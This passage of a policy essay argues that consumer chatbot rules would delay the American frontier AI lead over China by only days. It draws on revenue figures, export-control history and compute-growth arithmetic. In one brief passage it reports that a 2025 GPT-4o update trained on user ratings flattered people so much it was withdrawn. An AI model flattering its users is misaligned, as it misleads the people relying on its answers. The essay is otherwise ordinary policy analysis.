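Nvidia then lost its best advocate when Huang resigned in November over a personal relationship that raised national-security concerns. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) describes the scandal and his appearances before Congress as pushing Congress towards new limits. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to attach three export-control bills to the defence bill. According to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), the main terms would bar Nvidia and other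 American companies from selling Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, while Washington still allows H200 sales case by case. Congress has not yet voted on the final text, but it has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

Some supporters of controls think even this is too little. Pensalwar (2026), in *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls*, wants Congress to go further. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Ring of Global Compute and the Limits of Chip Export Controls* (2026), as its title suggests, also questions how much the controls can do. Neither objection helps the case against chatbot rules, because people who fear that China will get round the chip controls are still worried about compute.

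### Eighteen days of controls on Fable and Mythos

In June 2026 the Commerce Department extended export controls from chips and machines to two finished models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which were Anthropic's most advanced. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department's letter of 12 June required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to the models anywhere in the world. The law firm calls the step unprecedented. The Biden administration wrote a rule in January 2025 to control the parameters of the most advanced closed models, but the Trump administration dropped it before companies had to comply.

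Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* recounts that Anthropic switched the two models off, presumably because it had no quick way to check every user's nationality. The government did not publish the letter. Mayer Brown notes that the government authorised release to specific trusted partners while the controls were still in force. The government also asked OpenAI to release its new GPT-5.6 model only to vetted partners, according to the German broadcaster DW.

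Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. His explanation, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, rested on a new evaluation of "diversion risks", the danger that the technology would reach the wrong hands. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, describes the result as a fragile truce. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that no other agency had reviewed the decision and that none was required to (S&P Global, 2026).

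The administration had objected to states burdening AI companies, yet it took a leading company's two best models away from most of their users, Americans included, for 18 days. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that American developers must not be interrupted. It fits much better with the view that frontier models are strategic goods, and that keeping them from a rival can matter more than selling them. People who used Fable 5 in a chatbot lost it for those 18 days, but the order was about who could reach the model's capabilities, and nothing in the published accounts of the letter concerns how Claude talks to its users.

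It also restricted access rather than training, so it probably did little to slow Anthropic's next model. The clause on foreign employees might have slowed that model if it had stayed in force, since AI companies employ many researchers from abroad.

### How long is the lead?

Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, measured the lead in days in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). For each major open-weight model, he looked for the first date on which a public closed model had scored as well on an index of general ability. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with 337 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The highest-scoring model, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368 points.

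This compares open and closed models, but because the best open model is Chinese, it also gives a rough estimate of how far China trails the United States. Among open-weight models alone, China is ahead. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier, about three months further behind than Kimi.

The 93-day lag is only a rough measure. It was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's parameters on 4 November, and it has grown because 29 days have passed since then. The next big Chinese release will shorten it immediately, and the next American one may set a new standard for Chinese companies to match. The lag at release was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek's R1 and 95 for the earlier Kimi K3. With this much variation, the four-day delay in the hypothetical case of a chatbot rule that costs a company 1% of its revenue would be impossible to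 detect.

Other general estimates are similar. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. The gap is usually wider on harder or more specialised work. On a test using photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, open-weight models were about seven months behind.

The gap in cybersecurity matters more, because hacking is one of the clearest military uses of AI. In October, Barry estimated the lag at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report the underlying scores in *The Epoch Brief*. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which scored 157 in March, and GPT-5.5, which scored 162 in April. The best closed models had since reached 171. Some of these scores come from only a few tests.

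Government testers have found much the same. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in July that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.2 (the predecessor of GLM-5.3), trailed by four to seven months on cyber tasks. The gap was six to ten months in AISI's earlier tests. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models".

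Some observers think China is further behind overall. Dan Wang, a writer on Chinese technology, puts the American lead at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation, which is training a model on the answers of a stronger one. The test-based estimates compare only models that outsiders can use. American companies have stronger unreleased models, so their real lead may be longer, unless Chinese companies are holding back just as much.

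The gap in compute is far larger. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, a ratio of roughly seven to one. Wang gives the same ratio. These figures understate the compute Chinese developers can use, because they also rent chips abroad.

Epoch AI finds that the amount of new compute added each quarter doubles about every nine months. If China's total compute grew at that pace from a seventh of the American total, it would take just under three doublings, or about 25 months, to reach today's American level. So China is about two years behind in compute but only three to nine months behind in models. Published methods, distillation and clever engineering apparently make up much of the difference. This supports Abiri's point that capabilities spread quickly, and suggests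 how much Chinese developers might do with more chips. At the same growth rate, chip sales that doubled China's compute would cut the compute gap by nine months.

The race argument is strong for chips because selling them to China in bulk would directly supply what it is shortest of, and could reduce the American lead by months. A rule on chatbot notifications or personas would not change how many chips China or American developers have.

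### What a few months are worth

Some analysts think every week matters when the lead is this short. Rendall and colleagues, who oppose racing, cite an estimate that explains why. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse think a century of technological progress could well happen in ten years if nobody slows AI down. That is ten times the usual pace, so a three-month lead would be worth as much as a lead of two and a half years used to be. An air force with equipment two and a half years newer than its enemy's has a real advantage, though hardly an unbeatable one.

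In *The Compute Coalition*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) expect AI infrastructure to shape the global balance of power and think democracies have only a narrow window in which to pull ahead. People who believe time is short will naturally resent anything that looks like a delay.

Others think a lead of a few months matters little. A new capability adds to a country's power only once it is put to use, and Rendall and colleagues note the sceptics' point that even brilliant ideas must get through procurement and production. If an army takes five years to buy a new system, a three-month lead in the laboratory may make little difference. Spies could also wipe out a lead by stealing a model's parameters. Rendall and colleagues report James Fearon's argument that countermeasures could protect a country's nuclear weapons even against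 a superintelligent opponent, in which case an AI lead would not bring the total dominance that some hope for or fear.

For many security problems, too, a rival's absolute ability matters more than its rank. In October Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. It did this for six versions of Firefox, for roughly $1,000 each. By Epoch's measure the model was more than half a year behind the frontier, but the existence of a better American model is little help to a person whose browser GLM-5.3 can break into.

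How much a delay matters therefore depends on whether AI will soon start improving itself very quickly or will spread at the speed of earlier technologies. Nobody knows which will happen. But anyone who opposes a rule because weeks matter has to say how many weeks of delay it would cause, and the frontier rules now in force cause little delay.

### Frontier rules, counted in days

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and limit the most serious risks. It also protects whistleblowers and gives companies 15 days to report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it requires frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.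 A first violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million.

Both laws are mainly about disclosure. A developer can train a model of any size at any time, provided it publishes its safety plans and reports what goes wrong. Writing the reports takes staff time, including some from people who understand the models. For the smallest company the RAISE Act covers, the largest fine for a first violation is 0.2% of a year's revenue. Even if losing that share of revenue set the company back by the same share of a year, the delay would be less than a day.

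An Illinois law will go further. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An audit could take up a lot of engineers' time, though auditing a company once a year is still very different from licensing each model.

The race argument is stronger when a rule makes a company wait. Anthropic recently provided an example of waiting, although no law caused it. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment (getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend). Smaller research continues in the meantime. He also said the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model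 for research on making AI more capable.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the six-week training delay in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026). Its median estimate is that the delay puts off dangerous capabilities by two to three days, about 6% of the six weeks. By that estimate, subtracting the full six weeks from Raschka's 93 days, which would remove nearly half of them, greatly overstates the delay's effect.

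A gap of that kind makes sense. Researchers can use the six weeks to run experiments that improve the eventual training, and chips that are not training the big model can do other work. Other companies also keep working, and if OpenAI or Google reaches a capability first, the country has it whether or not Anthropic does. The estimate comes from a model of a fast-changing field, so the exact figure deserves little trust. But the forecasters expect AI that can replace the best human researchers to arrive very soon, which should make them more likely than most to value a few weeks.

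The result doesn't apply to every frontier rule. A law that made all American developers stop training for six weeks would remove the protection of having several developers, so the national delay could be much closer to six weeks. The Senate negotiators' idea of letting the government block unsafe models could also cause significant delay if officials used the power often, though blocking a release wouldn't necessarily stop a company from using the model in its own research. The race argument against regulation is strongest for rules like these, though Abiri's reply about security disasters applies to them too.

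If halting the main training run at one of the world's leading AI companies for six weeks changes the American lead by two or three days, then a chatbot age check, which halts no training, should change it by much less. It could have a larger effect only indirectly, such as through a large loss of revenue.

### What Trump and Xi talked about

A delay also matters less if the rival accepts similar limits. Trump met Xi twice in the autumn of 2026. When they met in September, Senate Democrats including Warren and Chuck Schumer were pressing Trump over his dealings with Xi, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). After that meeting, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for handling AI incidents.

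The two men discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but he gave no details. According to the Chinese account, cited in Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), both countries should keep AI "always under human control". Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

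This evidence is thin, and relaxing a chip control because of it would be rash. It does weaken the claim that China will never discuss limits. That claim matters a great deal for a rule on frontier training, but much less for age limits on companion chatbots, which America can adopt without waiting for China to do the same.

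## How much consumer revenue pays for frontier research

If a chatbot age check slows frontier research at all, it most likely does so by reducing the company's revenue, since it doesn't stop any training run. Users leave or pay less, the company buys less compute, and its next model arrives later. Of the four ways a chatbot rule could affect national strength, this one is the easiest to quantify, because Anthropic has just published its accounts and OpenAI's finance chief regularly gives figures to investors, some of whom pass them to reporters.

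The length of the delay depends on how much of a company's revenue comes from the users a rule affects, and on how much a slightly smaller budget slows research.

### Anthropic sells mostly to businesses

*Anthropic*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra, summarizes the accounts the company had to file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, more than seven times its revenue for the whole of 2025. Metered use, where customers pay for the amount of text the model reads and writes, brought in 79% of the nine-month revenue. Typical metered customers are companies that have built Claude into their own software and programming teams whose AI agents work for hours at a time. Subscriptions brought in the other 21%, or $6.9 billion.

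That 21% includes business spending, because many subscribers are businesses. Anthropic sells Team subscriptions to companies at $20 to $125 per person a month, and it charges larger organisations for both seats and usage. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Enterprise users who don't write code average under $75 a month. A $20 Pro plan on a personal credit card may also belong to a freelance programmer. Consumer spending can also fall outside the 21%. If a start-up builds a companion app on Claude and pays Anthropic by usage, the money comes from consumers but appears in the accounts as metered revenue.

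Anthropic's revenue by customer size is a better clue to how much consumers pay. In the year to September, about 11,900 customers spent at least $100,000 each and together supplied 74% of revenue. Some 40 million smaller customers supplied the other 26%, or about $230 each, close to the $240 annual price of a Pro plan. Many of them must be small businesses, so 26% is a generous upper limit on the share of revenue that consumers pay directly. Anthropic also has no advertising business (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*), so a limit on notifications would not reduce its advertising sales.

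Anthropic also has a lot of cash. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand, 19 times its subscription revenue for the nine months. The share sale then added tens of billions more. But Anthropic has also committed to spend about $895 billion on computing and infrastructure over the coming decades, almost $70 billion of it within a year. Its cash could make up for several years of weak subscription revenue, but only growing sales can pay for commitments that large. Revenue therefore matters to frontier research at Anthropic, but most of it comes from businesses.

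### OpenAI gets about half its revenue from consumers

A rule on consumer features could do more damage to OpenAI. The Next Web's *OpenAI CFO tells shareholders enterprise revenue has overtaken ChatGPT* reports that Sarah Friar, the finance chief, told a shareholder meeting in August that business revenue had overtaken consumer revenue, months earlier than she had forecast. At the start of 2026, 60% of revenue had come from consumers and 40% from businesses. By August, OpenAI was earning money at a rate of $40 billion a year, nearly $1 billion of it from advertising, which it had begun testing in ChatGPT in February.

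By November the rate was about $50 billion. *OpenAI第三季度营收预计增长50%，达到100亿美元* (杨, 2026) relays a *Wall Street Journal* report in which Friar described revenue as evenly split between businesses and consumers. She said that business revenue had doubled in the third quarter and consumer revenue had grown by 20%, for a total of $10 billion. If each half was $5 billion, the second quarter's total was about $6.7 billion, which matches the figure in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). On the same assumption, consumers supplied about 62% of revenue in the second quarter, so their share fell by about 12 percentage points in three months.

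OpenAI's revenue covers only about half of its costs, though. Dina reports an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion for the third quarter. Adding that to the $10 billion of revenue gives costs of $20.9 billion, of which consumers paid about 24%, businesses another 24%, and investors the rest. Anthropic's operating loss for the same quarter was only $567 million. It includes sales made through cloud partners in its revenue, while OpenAI counts only its share of some such sales. This difference distorts comparisons between the companies more than it distorts the split between consumers and businesses within each.

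OpenAI's growth has since stalled. The Chinese business site 虎嗅网, in *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), puts its annualized revenue at the end of November at about $50 billion, the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below the company's forecast for the quarter. The site expects OpenAI to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, 80% more than the company planned at the start of the year. Advertising has grown to $3 billion a year, or about 6% of revenue. Landymore (2026) explains in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* that the annualized figure is partly a forecast, because OpenAI combines its income from active subscriptions with a projection of how much customers will use its products.

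OpenAI is therefore the best case for the argument that consumer chatbot features matter to the race because consumer revenue funds frontier research. It is at the frontier, is short of money, and still depends on people chatting with ChatGPT for half of its sales.

### Google, Meta and SpaceX have other income

Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising beside search results, videos and social-media posts. Google's Gemini app passed a billion monthly users in August, according to Sacra, but Google could lose many of them without having to cut its research. Google also designs its own AI chips, runs its own data centres, and earns money from Anthropic's growth as an investor and as one of Anthropic's largest suppliers of compute.

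xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, belongs to SpaceX, a company that also launches rockets and sells satellite internet. SpaceX has another source of income that bears directly on the race argument. InterCapital's *Meet the Father of Claude*, an investment firm's profile of Anthropic, reports that Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for the use of its Colossus data centres. The contract runs until May 2029, though either side can leave on 90 days' notice.

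The contract shows how easily compute can move from one American developer to another. If a chatbot rule drove away so many Grok users that SpaceX no longer needed some of its chips, the company could rent them out, possibly to a competitor with a better model. Anthropic blamed most of a fall in its third-quarter profit margin on $5 billion of expensive short-term compute, so it evidently wanted chips badly enough to pay extra. While compute is that scarce, a company that buys less of it mostly leaves more for the others. The United States still has as many chips as before, even though that company falls behind its commercial rivals.

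### From lost revenue to lost days

A simple formula turns a smaller budget into a delay. Suppose that a company's compute multiplies by a factor *G* every year, and that a rule permanently removes a share *x* of the money that pays for it. At every moment afterwards, the company has only (1 − *x*) of the compute it would otherwise have had. It reaches any given level late, by the number of years it takes to grow back the missing share:

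setback in years = −ln(1 − *x*) / ln(*G*)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. If compute doubles every year and a company loses half its budget, the formula gives one year, since one doubling makes up for one halving.

To apply it to an age limit or a ban on romantic chatbots for minors, take a company like OpenAI in August:

- Revenue is $40 billion a year (reported).
- Consumers supply half of it (roughly what OpenAI reports).
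- Minors supply 5% of the consumer half (a guess).
- The rule drives away half of what minors spend (a guess, and probably a high one for a rule that leaves them free to use a chatbot for homework).
- The company cuts compute by the same percentage as it loses revenue (an assumption).
- Compute would otherwise quadruple every year, so *G* is 4 (an assumption).

The rule then costs $500 million a year, or 1.25% of revenue, and the setback is about three days. Updating the revenue to November's $50 billion doesn't change the setback, because the formula uses only the share of revenue.

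The size of the setback depends on the growth rate. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* (November 2026) reports that compute capacity grew 2.6 times in a year, close to the nine-month doubling time in the group's other work. With slower growth, a company takes longer to replace what it lost, so the setback rises to nearly five days.

The assumption about cuts is too pessimistic for OpenAI, because investors cover half its costs. If they go on covering the same deficit, a loss of 1.25% of revenue is a loss of only 0.6% of spending, and the setback falls to a little over two days. The same arithmetic works for larger losses:

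| What the rule removes | Share of revenue | Setback if compute grows 4× a year | Setback at 2.6× | Setback at 2.6× if investors cover the same deficit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of minors' spending | 1.25% | 3 days | 5 days | 2 days |
| All of minors' spending | 2.5% | 7 days | 10 days | 5 days |
| A tenth of all consumer revenue | 5% | 14 days | 20 days | 9 days |
| All consumer revenue | 50% | 6 months | 9 months | 3 months |

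Losing the whole consumer business would set OpenAI back by months (last row), and the American lead is only three to nine months, which is why the race argument sounds plausible to people who run these companies. But nobody is proposing to close ChatGPT. To delay OpenAI by even one month, a rule would have to remove about 15% of consumer revenue, or about a third if investors kept covering the same deficit. A rule about 14-year-olds could hardly do that. A strict limit on features that foster dependence might come closer, because it would apply to adults, who presumably provide most of the revenue.

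The effect is even smaller for Anthropic. If every customer who spends less than $100,000 counts as a consumer, which greatly overstates consumer revenue, and the guesses about minors stay the same, the rule removes 0.65% of revenue, or two and a half days.

Ordinary business decisions cost these companies more than the imaginary rule would. Anthropic estimates, according to Sacra, that price cuts lowered its revenue by about $600 million between the second quarter and the third, equal to 3.5% of third-quarter revenue. It also estimates that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms supplied 5–7% of revenue over the nine months. If Anthropic expelled them all, it would lose at least four times the share of revenue that OpenAI would lose under the imaginary rule, yet few people would say that enforcing its terms helps China.

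### Where the cuts would fall

The formula spreads a loss evenly over everything the company buys, but the company might not cut its spending evenly. Salaries and long data-centre contracts are hard to reduce quickly, so the whole loss could fall on whatever is flexible, which might be research compute. If research compute is a quarter of OpenAI's spending (another guess) and absorbs the entire loss, the cut to research is four times as deep, and the two days in the table become nine.

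A company that loses some teenage users has good reason to make research the last thing it cuts, because it would lose far more revenue if its models fell behind. According to 虎嗅网, people familiar with OpenAI's business gave the cool reception of its GPT-6.2 models as one of the main reasons for its weak sales. That can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI released GPT-6.2 only on 17 November and revenue had been flat since the end of September. But revenue also seemed to follow model quality earlier in the year, when it jumped by almost 50% in a quarter when customers liked the new models.

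The delay in the table is also fixed. The company stays five days behind where it would have been without the rule, because its smaller budget still grows at the same rate. But 1.25% less money might instead make research 1.25% slower permanently. The company would then lose between four and five days every year and be more than three weeks behind after five years. The rule would still be a minor nuisance in the first year, but an opponent could fairly object that the delay keeps growing.

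All of these are delays to one company. A chatbot law applies to every company at once, unlike Anthropic's decision to postpone a training run. But it wouldn't affect them equally, because Google hardly needs consumer chatbot revenue and Anthropic earns little of it. The United States as a whole would therefore lose less time than OpenAI would.

### Investors and future subscribers

OpenAI's investors are paying for more than its current revenue. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that the company is seeking up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, about 25 times its annualized revenue. An opponent of chatbot rules can argue that investors value OpenAI's enormous number of users, and that a rule that reduces this number would cost the company far more in investment than in sales.

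A falling valuation does less harm than the multiple of 25 suggests. At that price, $20 billion of shares is 1.6% of the company. If the rule lowers the valuation by 1.25%, the same shares bring in $250 million less, which is about 0.3% of what OpenAI spends in a year. The company can instead sell slightly more shares to raise the full $20 billion, in which case existing shareholders bear the loss and the research budget doesn't change.

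Investors can also overreact. OpenAI has cut the target for its current fundraising from $30 billion to $20 billion, and by 6 November it had raised only about $11 billion. The $10 billion cut is roughly an eighth of its yearly spending, so a chatbot rule could slow OpenAI by weeks if investors took it as a sign that ChatGPT had stopped growing. It would be strange to interpret a rule for minors that way, though. Investors are currently worried about slow sales and competition from Anthropic and Google.

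Anthropic's share sale also suggests that investors don't require a huge consumer audience. Landymore reports that the company raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering ever, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. That is more than OpenAI is seeking, although ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users and Anthropic has about 40 million customers outside its biggest accounts. At least this year, investors have paid more for large business customers than for a large consumer audience.

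The formula counts only what minors spend now, so it leaves out free users who later pay. ChatGPT has 100 million subscribers, about one for every twelve weekly users, and a teenager who grows up with it may subscribe at 20 or ask for it at work. But a rule on romantic personas doesn't keep teenagers away from ChatGPT, and one who leaves over it can come back at 18. The loss of future subscribers also doesn't support the view that a few days can decide the race because AI is about to change very fast. A 14-year-old whom OpenAI loses today would not have become an adult subscriber until around the end of 2030, and on that view the race would be over by then.

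Advertising is a more immediate way to earn money from people who never subscribe, and it gives a company a reason to keep them chatting. ChatGPT's adverts bring in $3 billion a year, or about $2.50 per weekly user. If a rule eliminated them all, for adults as well as minors, the formula gives a setback of about 24 days, or 11 if investors covered the same deficit. This figure is the most likely to go out of date, because the advertising business has tripled since August. If OpenAI comes to depend on advertising as Meta does, limits on notifications and other ways of prolonging use will cost it more than they would today.

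### Start-ups that sell only companions

A company whose only product is a companion chatbot could lose a much larger share of its revenue. If a third of its customers are under 18, a ban on romantic companions for minors could immediately cut its revenue by a third, and an age check might also drive away some adults. The company could close, so its founders and employees would have good reason to oppose the rule, and legislators should count their losses as a cost of it.

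A start-up's failure would reduce frontier capability only if the start-up trained frontier models, which almost none can afford to do. Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on compute and infrastructure in nine months. A start-up can instead rent a model from a larger company or download an open-weight one, and that model remains if the start-up fails.

Some money passes from companion apps to frontier developers, because apps that rent a model pay according to usage. These payments are limited by what users pay for the app, and the big model developers have far larger customers. Anthropic's five largest supplied about a quarter of its revenue. Losing the whole companion industry would presumably reduce Anthropic's revenue less than losing any one of those five, though the accounts don't separate companion apps from other customers.

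### Compute is only part of progress

The formula measures how late a company reaches a given amount of compute. The geopolitical race depends on how late it reaches a given capability, and better methods can achieve that capability without more chips. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published some evidence of this on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). According to the summary in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that set new records. Kaplan credits rapid progress in algorithms, the methods by which a model learns.

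Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of general ability because Anthropic had improved the later training. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was better at predicting text than o3 but scored 137 on the same index, compared with 149 for o3.

Kaplan's figure covers most of the year's models, but the largest ones, such as Fable and Mythos, may have used more compute, as Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply to a post in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, whom the Chinese technology site IT之家 quotes in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), still calls compute an important foundation of AI research.

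Better algorithms could shorten the setback, but how much depends on whether finding them takes more compute. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. If that would happen whatever the budget, it works like extra compute. Multiplied by the 2.6-fold annual growth in chips, it gives growth of 15.6 times a year, and at that rate a company makes up a 1.25% loss in less than two days instead of five.

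But researchers test new algorithms by training models, which takes chips. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) therefore uses a model in which money spent on compute also speeds up algorithmic progress. Some improvements also work well only at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers: a technique that makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient might make one 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. If algorithmic progress depended entirely on compute, a company whose compute ran five days late would also get its algorithms five days late, and the whole setback would be five days. The actual setback is probably between two and five days.

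The formula fails if progress accelerates itself until it is faster than exponential. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as a plan to reach that point by having AI systems build their own successors, and says the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't. A company with 1.25% less compute stays 1.25% short under steady exponential growth, but in a strong enough feedback loop the gap would keep widening. Anyone who expects such a loop has a reason to care about a loss of 1.25%, but has more reason to care about the price cuts, customer expulsions and disappointing models that cost these companies several times as much.

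## What chatbots add to and take from model development

Chatbot users can help a developer even if they never pay, because the developer can train later models on their conversations. But serving them uses chips that its researchers want. So a rule that drives some users away can slow frontier work by reducing revenue and training data, but can also speed it up by freeing chips.

### How a conversation becomes training data

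The simplest use of a conversation is as an example to imitate. Engineers pick exchanges that went well, or pay people to rewrite ones that went badly, and train the model to produce similar replies.

Ratings work less directly. When a user clicks a thumbs-up or chooses between two replies, the company learns which reply somebody preferred. From many such judgements it trains a second model, called a reward model, which gives any reply a score *r*. The usual method fits the scores to this formula:

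probability that a person prefers reply A to reply B = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

The person has an even chance of preferring reply A when the two replies score equally, and a 73% chance when A scores one point higher. The company then adjusts the chatbot's parameters so that its replies score higher. This method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, made ChatGPT possible.

The judgements don't have to come from users, though. When OpenAI built InstructGPT, ChatGPT's forerunner, in 2022, many of the prompts came from customers, but about 40 contractors ranked the replies. People preferred answers from a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Human judgement clearly helped a lot, and OpenAI needed only tens of thousands of prompts to get the benefit.

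Conversations also show a company where its model fails, so engineers can write new training exercises for it. This may be their most valuable use, and it doesn't require adding users' own words to the training data.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic may use

OpenAI may train its models on ChatGPT conversations and on data from Operator, its agent that uses a web browser for the customer, unless the user opts out, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. It does not train on temporary chats. It also excludes what business customers type and what other companies' software sends to its models, unless those customers choose to share it. OpenAI invites these customers to contribute feedback, test questions and training examples.

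These terms are the best support for the data argument. Many programmers who run agents for hours at a time do so under business contracts, so by default OpenAI can't train on their work. Consumer products supply real conversations that it can train on without asking each customer first. But "consumer" includes a programmer with a personal subscription, whose debugging sessions are presumably far more useful for training a coding model than a teenager's romantic chats.

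OpenAI says that shared content makes its models more accurate and improves their "general capabilities and safety". It attaches no figures to the claim.

Anthropic's history suggests that a company can do without most of this data. Until the autumn of 2025, Anthropic did not train on ordinary users' chats by default, except for conversations that users sent in as feedback or that its safety staff had flagged. In that period it released Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, whose scores on Epoch AI's index of general ability rose from 130 to 140. Most of this large gain came from better training after the first stage, which is the kind of training that users' conversations are supposed to help.

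Anthropic then changed its terms and began asking consumers for permission to train on their chats, saying that this would improve skills such as coding and reasoning. The data is evidently useful, since Anthropic was willing to annoy its users to get it, but a company can reach the frontier without it.

### Problems that a program can mark

Much of AI models' recent progress in mathematics and coding comes from a training method that needs no users. The developer gives the model a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a sum with a known result or software that must pass a set of tests. The model makes many attempts, the program marks them, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make successful kinds of attempt more likely.

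With R1-Zero, an experimental sibling of R1, DeepSeek showed how much a model can improve without ratings from chatbot users. DeepSeek started with a model that had been through only the first stage of training and rewarded it mainly for correct answers. The model's accuracy on the AIME, a math competition for strong American high-school students, rose from about 16% to more than 70%.

Developers train agents in much the same way. They build a practice website or a simulated office computer, set a task such as moving a booking to Thursday, and have a program check whether the booking moved.

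The method is limited because no program can reliably mark a legal memo, advice or an explanation for a confused student, so developers still need people's judgement for these. As developers use up the easily marked problems, evidence from real use may become more valuable. Such evidence can help even in coding. In 2025 the maker of the coding tool Cursor retrained the model that suggests a programmer's next lines, using a record of which suggestions programmers had accepted. The new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and the acceptance rate was 28% higher.

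That is a real gain from user data, and people who make the data argument should cite results like it. However, the data came from professionals at work, and it made a suggestion tool less annoying, which falls short of making a frontier model more capable.

### Without the teenagers

A ban on romantic chatbots for minors doesn't stop a company from training on minors' homework questions. A stricter law could exclude everything minors type. If minors produce a tenth of all conversations (a guess) and a company normally spends 30 days collecting enough for a round of training, the stricter law would extend that to a little over 33 days.

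Even that estimate is too high, because it assumes the company uses every conversation it gets. If each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users had one conversation a week and OpenAI kept one in a thousand, it would still collect more than a million conversations every week, compared with the tens of thousands of prompts used to train InstructGPT. It could replace minors' conversations with adults' without losing time.

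Variety in training data is harder to replace than quantity. A model that never learns from teenagers might tutor them less well, or miss the way a 14-year-old hints at self-harm. Legislators could avoid much of this loss by letting companies use teenagers' conversations for safety work. Training without those conversations would hardly affect what the model can do in cyber operations or AI research.

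Companion conversations may be harder to replace as training data. They run for months, they are full of emotion, and no program can grade them, so users' reactions are nearly the only guide to what worked. But those reactions are a bad guide because people reward flattery. OpenAI had to withdraw a 2025 update to GPT-4o, trained partly on user ratings, because it flattered people so much. A developer that left romantic conversations out of its training data might get a better model.

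### How companies divide their chips

A chip that is answering customers can't run an experiment at the same time. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, and that over the year it split its compute roughly evenly between research and serving users. For Anthropic, the accounts it filed before selling shares allow a more recent estimate. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, puts the share that served customers at less than a third. The best figures for both companies are these:

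| | Serving customers | Research and training |
|---|---|---|
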